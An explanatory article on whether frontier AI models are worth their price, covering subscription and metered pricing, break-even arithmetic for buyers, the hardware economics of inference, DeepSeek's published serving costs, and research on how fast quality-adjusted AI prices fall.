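# Is frontier AI worth its price? Inference costs, productivity gains and the reasons for adoption

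## What does it mean for an AI tool to be worth its price?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Examples in December 2026 are Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. People use them to write and summarise documents, program computers and analyse data. They pay either a monthly subscription or a charge based on how much text the model handles. Bills range from $20 a month for one person to several thousand dollars a month per employee at the firms that use AI most heavily.

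A tool is worth its price if the buyer is better off buying it than going without it. For an AI tool, the invoice usually covers only part of the cost, and saved time, the easiest benefit to count, can be misleading.

### Tokens and the two ways of paying

A company trains a model by running a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The developer pays for training once per model, but every request uses chips and electricity, so the cost of inference grows with use.

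Models read and write text in tokens, short strings of characters. OpenAI estimates in *Understanding and counting tokens* that one token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Providers count several kinds of tokens separately. Input tokens are the text sent to the model, including any attached document, and output tokens are the text it writes. Cached tokens are repeated input, which the provider bills at a discount because it can reuse earlier work. Reasoning tokens are text that a model generates to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI bills them as output but does not display them as part of the answer, so a two-line reply can cost more than a page of prose.

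Under metered pricing, the customer pays for the tokens used. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and cached input costs 20 cents. OpenAI charges the same $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the cheap end, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* gives that small model's rates as 10 cents and 50 cents for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, one-eightieth of the Fable price. (Longer prompts cost five times as much.)

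Suppose a manager asks a model to summarize a 3,000-word report, which is about 4,000 tokens. The model generates 3,000 reasoning tokens and then a 750-word summary, which takes another 1,000 tokens. On Fable, the input costs 3.2 cents and the output 16 cents, about 19 cents in all. The same token counts on Haiku would cost a quarter of a cent. But models split the same text differently and write different amounts of reasoning, so OpenAI warns customers that a lower price per million tokens does not necessarily mean a lower total cost.

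The alternative is a flat monthly subscription for each person. Anthropic's paid individual plans cost $20, $100 and $200 a month when billed monthly, according to the December 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *Claude Subscription Plans & Pricing 2026* (2025). OpenAI sells ChatGPT Pro at $100, $200 and $500, according to its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, and in January 2026 it priced its two smaller plans at $8 and $20.

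A subscription fee buys a limited amount of use. Anthropic sets a weekly limit and, on most plans, a five-hour limit as well. Its $20 plan does not include Fable unless the subscriber buys extra credits, and on the $100 and $200 plans Fable can take up at most half of the weekly limit. Providers can also change the allowance without changing the price. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI reduced the allowance on its $200 ChatGPT plan, citing more efficient models, and existing subscribers moved to the smaller allowance after 29 October.

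### Cost, price, full cost and value

People who argue about AI spending often confuse four amounts. The provider's cost is what Anthropic or OpenAI spends to deliver the service. The price is what the buyer pays for it. The buyer's full cost is the price plus the cost of the time spent setting up the tool, learning to use it, and checking and correcting its output. The value of the result is the most the buyer would have paid for it.

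If a provider's cost exceeds its price, the provider is losing money and the price may not last, but its customers could be getting a bargain in the meantime. AI companies' losses, whatever their size, are therefore not evidence that AI is useless to its buyers. A rising bill isn't evidence of rising value either, since a firm can spend more on tokens and get nothing extra for them. A buyer benefits only if the tool's value exceeds its full cost, which includes the time colleagues spend checking the work as well as the price.

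The full cost of using an AI tool can be much higher than its price. In *The price of AI is not the cost of AI*, an article for IBM, Bellio (2026) imagines a software team that gives an AI coding assistant 100 bugs to fix. The tokens cost $30 in total, including retries, while the team's existing process would cost $100 per bug, or $10,000. If we assume, for illustration, that a developer whose time costs $60 an hour takes 20 minutes to review each patch, review costs $2,000, more than 60 times the token bill. The team must also pay someone to fix the 40 bugs for which, in Bellio's example, the assistant produced no acceptable patch.

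In this example, halving token prices would save the team $15, while a better model whose patches took one minute less to review would save it $100. Bellio similarly concludes that the savings from cheap models disappear if the work needs extra corrections. OpenAI makes much the same argument when it sells GPT-6 Astra as needing fewer tokens and fewer retries per task. OpenAI has an obvious interest in customers accepting this argument, but the arithmetic holds wherever human time is the larger part of the cost.

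### The break-even rule

The simplest test of whether a tool pays for itself compares its price with the working time it saves. If a tool costs P dollars a month and an hour of the worker's time costs the employer w dollars (wages plus taxes and benefits), the tool breaks even when it saves

hours per month = P ÷ w.

If a worker's time is worth $60 an hour, a $20 monthly plan must save 20 minutes a month to cover its price, and a $200 plan must save 3 hours 20 minutes. Fortune (2026) reported bills of roughly $7,200 a month per employee at the most AI-intensive 1% of firms in one set of spending data. A bill that size must save 120 hours a month per employee.

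Twenty minutes a month is about one minute per working day, and a regular user of a competent assistant almost certainly saves that much. A full-time month has about 160 working hours, so an employee whose bill requires saving 120 hours would have to do what would otherwise take 280 hours, the work of one and three-quarter people. Someone who asks a chatbot questions will not manage this, but someone who directs many agents conceivably could. Agents are models that are called repeatedly and use tools to work through many steps by themselves.

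A careful buyer would replace price in the rule with full cost, which includes the time spent checking the tool's output and learning to use it. Checking time is subtracted from the time saved. If a $200 monthly plan saves a worker five hours of drafting a month but adds two hours of checking, the net saving is three hours, worth $180 at $60 an hour, and the plan loses money. Learning time is a one-off cost that the buyer can spread over the life of the tool. Four hours of learning cost $240, or $20 a month over the first year, which doubles the effective price of a $20 plan and raises its break-even point to 40 minutes saved a month. That is still easy to reach, but the example suggests why a cheap tool can be expensive for a firm to introduce, particularly if it changes every few months and staff have to learn it again.

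### What the hours leave out

Time saved is a poor measure of an AI tool's value when the tool changes the quality of the work. A tax adviser who spends the usual two hours on a memo but notices an exemption with a model's help has saved no time, yet may have saved the client thousands of dollars. Errors reduce the tool's value, and one wrong figure that gets past the reviewer can cost more than a year of saved minutes is worth. Because such errors are occasional and may surface late, a firm that tracks hours for a month will probably miss them.

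The rule also overstates the value of work that nobody would have done without the tool. Say a shopkeeper has a model write a stock-tracking program that would have taken a hired programmer 20 hours. At $60 an hour, the rule gives a saving of $1,200. But the shopkeeper would not have paid that much, so the program is worth less to the shop, perhaps $900 or perhaps $50, depending on how much the shopkeeper wanted it. In such cases, multiplying hours by wages gives only an upper limit on the value.

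The value of saved time also depends on where it goes. A salaried employee who finishes early and goes home benefits, but the employer has paid for the tool and received the same work as before. Even when everyone stays busy, work finished faster at one stage may pile up at the next, and customers gain little while it waits. A staff engineer at a financial technology company told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter on the software industry, that some developers there were spending $500 a day on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The engineer thought productivity had risen, but human review of the code had become the bottleneck.

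The Australian Treasury included this condition in its own version of the rule. In 2024, when the models behind such tools were much weaker than today's, it gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 218 staff for 14 weeks, Information Age reported. A mid-level official would have to redirect only about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value tasks to cover the licence, according to the Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025). Requiring staff to redirect time is stricter than requiring them only to save it, and it is a better test. But the evaluators did not measure how much time staff saved on the basic administrative tasks where Copilot helped most, so the evaluation does not establish that anyone redirected that much time. Staff also used the tool less than the Treasury had expected.

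### The average dollar and the last dollar

A firm can gain a great deal from AI on average and still waste part of what it spends. The reason is that people tend to apply a tool first where it helps most. Take an invented employee whose AI use grows in three steps, with an hour again costing $60:

| Monthly spending | Extra hours saved | Value of those hours |
|---|---|---|
| First $20 | 5 | $300 |
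| Next $180 | 10 | $600 |
| Next $300 | 2 | $120 |

Altogether the firm spends $500 and gets back $1,020, about two dollars for every dollar, so it is better off than it would be with no AI. But a manager who looks only at the totals would miss that the last $300 brought in just $120. The firm would be $180 a month better off if it had stopped at $200. Economists call the return on the last step of spending the marginal value, and it is the figure to use when deciding whether to spend more or less, since the average return only shows whether the tool is worth having at all.

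The billing method affects how much people overuse AI. On a flat plan, an extra request costs the user nothing until the allowance runs out, so trivial requests are harmless. On a metered company account, those requests cost the employer money, but the employee never sees the bill. In *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (Axios, May 2026), a chief technology officer said employees were using AI models to check the weather, and an AI consultant described a client that had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to set usage limits on its Claude licences. The consultant did not name the client, so the story is hard to check, and it would be an extreme case even if true.

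Firms can also err by spending too little. A senior developer at a games studio of about 5,000 people told The Pragmatic Engineer that the studio had not rolled out Claude Code because $200 a month per developer seemed too much. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, that decision makes sense only if the tool would save each developer less than 3 hours 20 minutes a month, after subtracting the time spent checking its output. Averages across the economy hide both kinds of firm. In a survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, more than half of companies expected to spend at most $200 per employee on AI in 2026, but the raw average was $3,108 because a few firms spend far more. Comparing the average gain with the average bill may therefore mean comparing one group of firms' benefits with another group's costs.

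Whether a frontier model is worth its price also depends on what it adds over a cheaper one. For the manager's summary, Fable cost about 19 cents more than Haiku, which is worth paying if its better summary saves the manager 12 seconds. The higher price is harder to justify for an agent that writes five million output tokens on a programming job. At the short-prompt rate, the output costs $200 on Fable and $2.50 on Haiku, so Fable has to save over three hours more than Haiku does, or produce something Haiku cannot. Companies seem to be making this comparison. Fortune reported that by September 2026 some were setting defaults that steered employees from frontier models to cheaper ones.

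Defenders of the spending argue that an hour of skilled work costs so much more than the tokens needed to save it that even clumsy use saves money. They add that the heaviest buyers, who have the most reason to check, keep buying. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI industry, estimates that the top tenth of customers provide most of the revenue and are very unlikely to cut back in the near term. Sceptics answer that few firms have measured the hours saved, that checking and idle time take up much of the time users believe they save, and that many companies bought AI because executives feared being left behind. Axios reported that Uber's chief operating officer has called AI costs "harder to justify".

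## What does it cost to run a frontier model?

A provider's main cost in answering a request is the use of expensive chips for a few seconds. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many multiplications at once. Most published figures are for the H100, an older Nvidia chip that is still widely available to rent. It can do about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second at 16-bit precision and read 3.3 terabytes a second from its 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The cost of a job depends largely on which of these two limits it reaches first.

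### One request, step by step

Suppose someone attaches a long report and asks for a summary. The model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, held in the chips' memory. In the first phase, prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel. They load each block of weights once and apply it to thousands of tokens, which keeps their arithmetic circuits busy. They also compute intermediate results for every token and keep them in memory for the model to use later. These saved results are called the key-value cache or, more plainly, the stored context.

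The second phase, decode, produces the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model must finish one before starting the next. For every new token, the chips must read the weights again, along with the stored context, and they do only about two arithmetic operations with each weight they read.

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Eight H100s working together need about 5 milliseconds to read it from memory, but less than 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. When they generate text for a single user, their arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

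Output tokens cost more than input tokens because chips use less of their arithmetic capacity when generating output (decode) than when reading input (prefill). Erdil's mathematical model of serving costs, published by the research group Epoch AI in *Inference economics of language models* (2025), implies that chips serving Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 70B use about 17% of that capacity in decode. Erdil expects 50% or more in prefill, so an input token should cost about a third as much as an output token. Elsewhere the paper puts the efficiency gap at three to five times. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on both Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, the top of that range.

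Long contexts are expensive because the chips reread the stored context for every output token. Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model from 2024, stores about 360 kilobytes for each token of context. With a 100,000-token prompt, the chips have to read 36 gigabytes of stored context for each output token. Erdil calculates that this reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens at $2 an hour per H100. Serving more users at once does little to reduce the figure, since users share the weights but each has a separate stored context. Once eight such requests run together, the chips spend more time reading stored contexts than reading the weights.

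Designers have therefore worked to shrink the stored context. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth of Mistral's figure. The position paper *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) cites DeepSeek's own technical report that its later V4 model needs about 10% as much memory as V3.2 to store the context of million-token prompts. Long contexts still cost more to serve, which may be why Anthropic charges a higher rate for long Haiku prompts.

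### From hourly cost to cost per token

To turn hardware costs into a cost per token, divide:

cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour.

For example, eight chips that rent for $3 an hour each cost $24 an hour in total. If together they generate 10,000 tokens a second, or 36 million an hour, a million tokens cost about $0.67. At only 500 tokens a second, or 1.8 million an hour, the cost rises to about $13 per million. People who calculate the cost this way usually count only output tokens, so the price of the output includes the cost of processing the input.

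A twentyfold range on the same machines may sound contrived, but Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured one that was wider still. Patil, an independent researcher, ran three small open-weight models on H100s costing $6.98 an hour each and varied how many requests arrived per second. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Requests per second | Median wait for the first token | Cost per million output tokens |
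|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 seconds | $7.60 |
| 10 | 0.05 seconds | $0.79 |
| 25 | 0.11 seconds | $0.37 |
| 50 | 0.42 seconds | $0.32 |
| 200 | 3.7 seconds | $0.31 |

Across all three models, the cost ran from $0.21 to $15.25. The models are far smaller than frontier models and the $6.98 rent is high, so the dollar amounts don't carry over, though the shape of the curve should. Patil complains that public cost calculators either assume the chips are fully busy or ask the user to guess how busy they are. At one request a second, a calculator that assumed full use would have put the Llama model's cost at $0.31, when the true cost was 24 times as high.

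### Batching, and the price of speed

The cost falls because of batching. The chips collect requests from many users and advance all of them by one token in the same pass, so that one reading of the weights serves everybody. Erdil gives a formula for the best batch size in the simplest case, with short contexts and one chip:

best batch size = p × C ÷ (2 × B),

where p is the number of bytes per weight, C the chip's arithmetic operations per second and B the bytes it can read per second. For an H100 at 16-bit precision this comes to about 300 requests. The size of the model drops out of the formula, because a bigger model needs more reading and more arithmetic in the same proportion.

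Below 300 simultaneous requests, an extra user costs almost nothing, since the chip has to read the weights anyway. Above 300, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so everyone waits longer and the cost per token stops falling. Under these idealised assumptions, a 70-billion-parameter model at $2 per chip-hour costs about $24 per million tokens with one user and 8 cents with 300. Real systems save less. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues put 2,993 medical questions to a 30-billion-parameter model on two Nvidia A800 chips. Running 48 questions at a time instead of eight reduced the hardware cost from 89 cents to 34 cents.

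So far speed and low cost don't conflict, because 300 users each get their tokens as fast as one user would. They start to conflict when a provider wants to generate tokens faster than one chip can read the weights. It can divide the weights among more chips so that each reads less, but the chips must then exchange partial results about four times in each of the model's layers. An exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds in Erdil's model. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so the exchanges add more than 2 milliseconds to every token, however many chips share the work. They also take longer when the batch is large, which pushes fast services towards small, inefficient batches. Beyond a certain point, adding chips slows the model down. For Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights, Erdil puts the maximum speed at 152 tokens a second for each user, on 24 H100s.

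Providers have to choose a point on this curve, and costs rise steeply at higher speeds. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs B300* benchmark, running DeepSeek's R1 model on Nvidia's newer B200 chip costs $0.66 per million tokens when each user gets 78 tokens a second. At 143 tokens a second it costs $2.16, and at 207 it costs $5.80, so the cost rises almost ninefold while the speed rises less than threefold.

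Some buyers will pay extra for faster output. Erdil could match providers' 2024 offerings only by assuming that the value of a token rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so that a token delivered twice as fast is worth about eight times as much. This estimate comes from fitting a curve to the market, not from surveying buyers. But OpenAI does offer a coding model that runs at 1,000 tokens a second on special Cerebras chips, according to mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference*. Customers who can wait get about half off if they let providers run their work in batches when convenient.

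Guaranteeing even an ordinary response speed raises the cost per token. Patil calculated the cost of giving 99% of requests their first token within 0.3 seconds and holding later tokens to a similar standard. Depending on the model, each token cost 13% to 91% more than at full load. A chatbot therefore cannot achieve the figures in the bottom row of the table above, because its users would not tolerate waiting several seconds for the first word.

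### How providers lower the cost

A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so it needs about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary ("dense") model of the same size. The saving on memory reads is less reliable, because different users' tokens use different experts. Each layer of DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of its 256 experts for each token. If the experts were chosen at random, Erdil's formula implies that the model would read 3% of their weights for a batch of one, 64% for a batch of 32 and 96% for a batch of 100.

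A mixture-of-experts model is cheap to run only when the batch is large enough to spread the cost of reading its weights from memory over many tokens. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) concludes that these models need significantly more simultaneous users than dense models to reach the same economies of scale. Big providers have enough users, but a hospital or law firm running its own copy may not, and a smaller dense model could well be cheaper for that buyer.

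Lower numerical precision means storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. The chips have less data to read, and recent ones also do arithmetic faster in the shorter formats. In Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B costs $0.70 per million tokens with 16-bit weights, $0.37 with 8-bit and $0.23 with 4-bit, and each reduction also makes it faster. Patil found that going from 16 to 8 bits raised maximum output by 31% for the dense model and by about 70% for two mixture-of-experts models. On the older A100 chip, which has no circuits for that 8-bit format, the dense model's maximum output fell. Rounding the weights can also make a model less accurate, so a provider has to check that the cheaper version still gives acceptable answers.

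Speculative decoding lets a large model produce more than one token per pass. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and because the draft already exists, the large model can check them all in parallel in a single pass. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one, and then drafting resumes. The acceptance test is designed to give every possible text exactly the same probability as if the large model had written it alone. If the large model accepts each token with 80% probability and the small model drafts four at a time, Erdil's formula gives about three tokens per pass. At a fixed cost per token, his model predicts that speculative decoding makes Llama 3 70B 66% faster and doubles the speed of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

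The technique uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, so it helps most when batches are small. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) found that one form of it made performance worse in tests on AMD MI355X chips that were already processing very large batches.

Prompt caching reduces the work of prefill. When a request begins with text that the provider has processed recently, the chips can load the stored context instead of computing it again. Agents benefit most, because they resend their whole history at each step. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls that all begin with the same 50,000 tokens. On Fable, those million input tokens would cost $8 at the full price. If the first call is billed at the full price and the other 19 at the cached price, the total is 59 cents, ignoring any fee for storing the cache. Caching doesn't reduce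 the work of decode. The chips still have to read the whole stored context for every token they generate, so a very long conversation stays expensive to continue.

The last method is to keep the chips busy. A provider pays for its hardware around the clock, and if customers use it for only 12 hours a day, each token costs twice as much as it would with steady demand. Companies with customers in many time zones have an advantage, as do those with research jobs that can run at night.

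### One day of DeepSeek's costs

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of what it costs to run a large AI service. It gives figures for serving V3 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, over the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025. Both models are much weaker than the frontier models of December 2026. They ran on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

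| Item | Figure for the 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Chips in use, on average | 1,814 |
| Input tokens | 608 billion, including 342 billion from the cache |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Hardware cost, assuming $2 per chip-hour | $87,072 |
| Revenue if every token had sold at R1's list price | $562,027 |

If the whole cost is assigned to output, a million output tokens cost 52 cents. The company also reported that a server with eight chips read about 73,700 input tokens a second during prefill, or wrote about 14,800 output tokens a second during decode. At $16 an hour per server, that works out at 6 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens. For the day's traffic, reading cost about $37,000 and writing about $50,000, which together match the reported total.

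By this measure, output cost five times as much as input, the same ratio as in Anthropic's prices. But this understates the cost of uncached input, because more than half of the input tokens came from the cache. If cached tokens count as free, uncached input cost about 14 cents per million tokens, and output cost only about twice as much.

DeepSeek kept costs low partly by generating text slowly for each user. Users got 20 to 22 tokens a second on average, far below the speeds in the SemiAnalysis benchmark, and accepting this low speed let DeepSeek run very large batches. It spread each copy of the model over 144 chips for decode, so that each chip held only a few experts and received enough tokens to keep those experts in use. At night, when demand fell, it moved some of the chips to research and training.

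DeepSeek's theoretical revenue exceeded its cost by 545%, a figure that news reports emphasized. DeepSeek wrote that its real revenue was "substantially lower" because V3 was priced well below R1, the website and app were free, and there were discounts at night. It did not disclose its actual revenue. The cost figure, $87,072, covers only the assumed rent on the chips and leaves out staff and the cost of training the models.

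The technical half of DeepSeek's account has held up well. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (May 2025) described an open-source copy of the system running on 96 rented H100s. Each eight-chip server produced 22,300 output tokens a second, for about 20 cents per million. The test used uniform prompts of 2,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's chips read an average of 4,989 tokens of stored context for each token they wrote, so part of the test's speed advantage over DeepSeek comes from an easier workload. Still, an outside team reached similar numbers, which makes it hard to argue that DeepSeek made up its figures.

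### Chips and electricity in 2026

DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour is below recent market rates. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that chips for immediate rental had sold out. Rent normally falls as a chip ages, so an increase of almost 40% in five months shows that demand had grown much faster than supply.

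Renting an H100 without a long contract costs about $2 to $12 an hour, with most prices between $2 and $7. These figures come from Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, an article for the rental marketplace Akash, updated in November, which gives a market median of about $3.39. Amazon's cloud division charged $5.97 an hour for H100s reserved in advance, according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). At the $3.39 median, DeepSeek's day would have cost about $148,000 instead of $87,000.

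Companies that own their chips pay less. SemiAnalysis puts the full cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.30 an hour, and a B200 at $1.95, at August 2025 prices. But in its *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100* benchmark, running R1 at 42 tokens a second per user costs 11 cents per million tokens on B200s and $1.36 on H100s. Since the B200 costs 50% more per hour, it must be producing about 18 times as many tokens in that time. Faster hardware alone is unlikely to explain that much, so some of the gap probably comes from software tuned for the newer chip.

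Better software can lower costs quickly. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, in April 2026, Shan and colleagues began testing it on several kinds of chips. Within about six weeks, better software had raised the output of the same B200 chips by about 1.7 times. By June, a GB300 system, in which 72 Nvidia chips work as one machine, could serve the model for 15.6 cents per million output tokens, at 50 tokens a second per user. That is less than a third of the 52 cents that DeepSeek's one-day data implies for smaller models at less than half the speed. But the new figure comes from a benchmark with a steady load and assumes that the operator owns the hardware, so a real service would cost more to run.

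Electricity is a small part of the total. Zhuang and colleagues divided the hourly cost of an A800, about 78 cents, into 64 cents of depreciation over three years, 8 cents of electricity and 6 cents of maintenance. They left out the server around the chip, the network and the staff, and including these would make electricity's share smaller still. The share is similar for the B200, which needs about 2.17 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads, according to Shan and colleagues. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 22 cents an hour, or 11% of what SemiAnalysis says the chip costs to own and run.

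Electricity costs correspondingly little per token. Shan and colleagues measured nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt for V4 Pro on B200s, or about 2 joules per token. A million tokens therefore use a little over half a kilowatt-hour, which costs 6 cents at the same assumed rate. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* gives 3 to 4 joules per token, before cooling, as typical for a much smaller model of about 65 billion parameters, and about 1.2 joules with 4-bit weights.

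Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the cost of a token by only about a tenth. A shortage of electricity is more serious, because a data centre with a 100-megawatt connection can't run more chips than that will supply, whatever its operator is willing to pay. The paper argues that power and cooling now limit output in some regions. Where power is the limit, software that gets 1.7 times as many tokens from each megawatt gives the operator 1.7 times as many tokens to sell.

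### Estimates for closed models

All the measured figures above are for open-weight models, which anyone can run and time. For closed models like Fable and GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders don't know how many parameters the models have, how many chips they run on or how large the batches are. Published costs for these models are estimates that depend on guesses about all three.

Erdil's model gives a cost of $4.53 per million output tokens for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, running on 100 H100s at $2 an hour each. The GPT-4 design it assumes comes from a 2023 report by the analysts Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong, not from OpenAI. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) estimates $1 to $2 per million tokens for models of the GPT-5 and Claude 4 generation. It assumes 400 to 800 billion parameters, all used for every token, and chips that cost $10,000 a year and sustain 3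 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Press estimates that operating costs could add another 50% to 100%. The arithmetic would cost less if these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Press found the result roughly consistent with posted API prices after adding a profit margin, but this is weak support because the size of the margin is also unknown.

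The cost formula allows a rough check on current prices. Fable's output price is $40 per million tokens. At $3 per chip-hour, the hardware would cost more than that only if each chip generated fewer than 21 tokens a second across all its users. DeepSeek's chips generated about 1,850 a second during decode in early 2025. Fable is probably a much larger model, and it may run faster for each user, but it would have to be nearly 90 times less efficient than DeepSeek's model for the hardware to cost more than the list price. That is unlikely, though many customers pay less than the list price, and the calculation leaves out training costs.

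## Why do AI bills rise while tokens get cheaper?

A bill for metered AI use is the product of three numbers:

bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token.

Suppose a firm runs 1,000 tasks a month, each using 2 million tokens at $1 per million. It pays $2,000 for 2 billion tokens. A year later the price has halved to 50 cents, but the firm uses five times as many tokens and pays $5,000. The bill rises because use has grown by a larger factor than the price has fallen.

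Whether the $5,000 invoice leaves the firm worse off depends on how it used the tokens. If it now runs 5,000 tasks of the same size as before, each one costs $1 instead of $2, and the firm gets five times the work for two and a half times the money. If it still runs 1,000 tasks but each uses 10 million tokens, a task costs $5, and the results need to be much better than before to justify the increase.

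### The price of a fixed result

Models change every few months, so comparing token prices over time means comparing different products. Economists correct for this with a quality-adjusted price, which for AI is the price of reaching a fixed level of performance, whichever model is used. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2026) estimates how fast this price falls.

The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used archived web pages from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, to find the lowest available token prices for each model at various dates between April 2024 and November 2025. They took each model's test scores and the number of tokens it used from Epoch AI's benchmark database. They multiplied tokens by price to get the cost of a whole test, so a model with cheap tokens doesn't look cheap if it uses ten times as many of them.

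They used three tests. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 hard science questions, OTIS Mock AIME (AIME for short) of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified of real software faults to fix. For each test they fitted the equation

log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time,

where logit(score) is log(score ÷ (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The b term allows for the fact that better scores usually cost more, which leaves c as the yearly change in cost among models with the same score. For GPQA Diamond, c is about −1.67 in natural logarithms, so the cost falls each year by a factor of e<sup>1.67</sup>, or 5.3.

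In their main analysis, Gundlach and colleagues left out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a careful buyer would ignore it.

| Test | Yearly fall in cost, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

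They summarise this as a five- to tenfold fall each year. The programming result deserves little weight because it comes from 13 data points, and its interval ranges from costs rising by almost half each year to costs falling 32-fold. That is unfortunate, since businesses spend most of their AI money on programming.

New abilities also get cheaper much faster than those that were already cheap. The cost of scoring in the highest band of GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band.

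### Algorithms, hardware and competition

A price can fall because models need less computation, because chips get cheaper, or because sellers accept thinner margins. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues first looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of serving them. A fall in those prices should therefore mostly reflect technical progress. Among open-weight models, the cost of achieving a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold a year on AIME.

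They then divided by the improvement in hardware. Their figure for this comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a given amount of chip performance drops 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. What remains is a little over three, which they credit to algorithms. The category is broad and takes in better training data and mixture-of-experts designs as well as cleverer code. The gap between open-weight models and the whole market they credit to competition. On their figures, the three factors multiply out as follows:

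| Test | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.2 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 5.3 |
| AIME | 3.3 | 1.43 | 2.5 | 11.7 |

The split holds only if sellers of open-weight models kept their margins steady, which is doubtful. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of list prices, finds a break in the price trend in May 2024, when DeepSeek entered the market with its V2 model at 14 cents per million input tokens and set off a cross-border price war. Gundlach and colleagues' data begin a month earlier. If the price war squeezed margins on open-weight models too, some of what they attribute to algorithmic progress is due to competition.

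The trend in hardware costs may have reversed since. H100 rents were climbing by March 2026, and *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rental prices and token prices moved in opposite directions over the year. Newer chips still do far more work per dollar than old ones, but providers that rent chips by the hour can no longer count on rents falling.

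### Why Epoch AI found much faster falls

People often quote far larger numbers. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier et al., Epoch AI, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the level. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold per year. GPT-4 scored 33% and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million tokens.

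Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimates differ from those of Cottier's team. Cottier's team compared prices per token, which makes models that need more tokens to reach the same score look cheaper than they are. Their data also include the first years of the market, when prices may have dropped unusually fast. Finally, they used almost ten times fewer models for each estimate.

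The 900-fold annual decline is an extrapolation from the steepest trend in Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. That trend is based on four models released between May and December 2024. Over those seven months, the actual price fell about 62-fold, from $7.50 to 12 cents. Extending the fitted line to a full year gives a drop of about 900-fold, but nobody saw prices fall that far in a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest drops were recent and might not persist. For a buyer planning next year's budget, a five- to tenfold annual decline is a safer assumption, though that range is also based on past prices, from 2024 and 2025.

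### The best model costs more to run

A buyer who always wants the best available model faces rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running whichever model held the record on each test at a given time, and found that it rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. This can happen even as inference gets cheaper. In their example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

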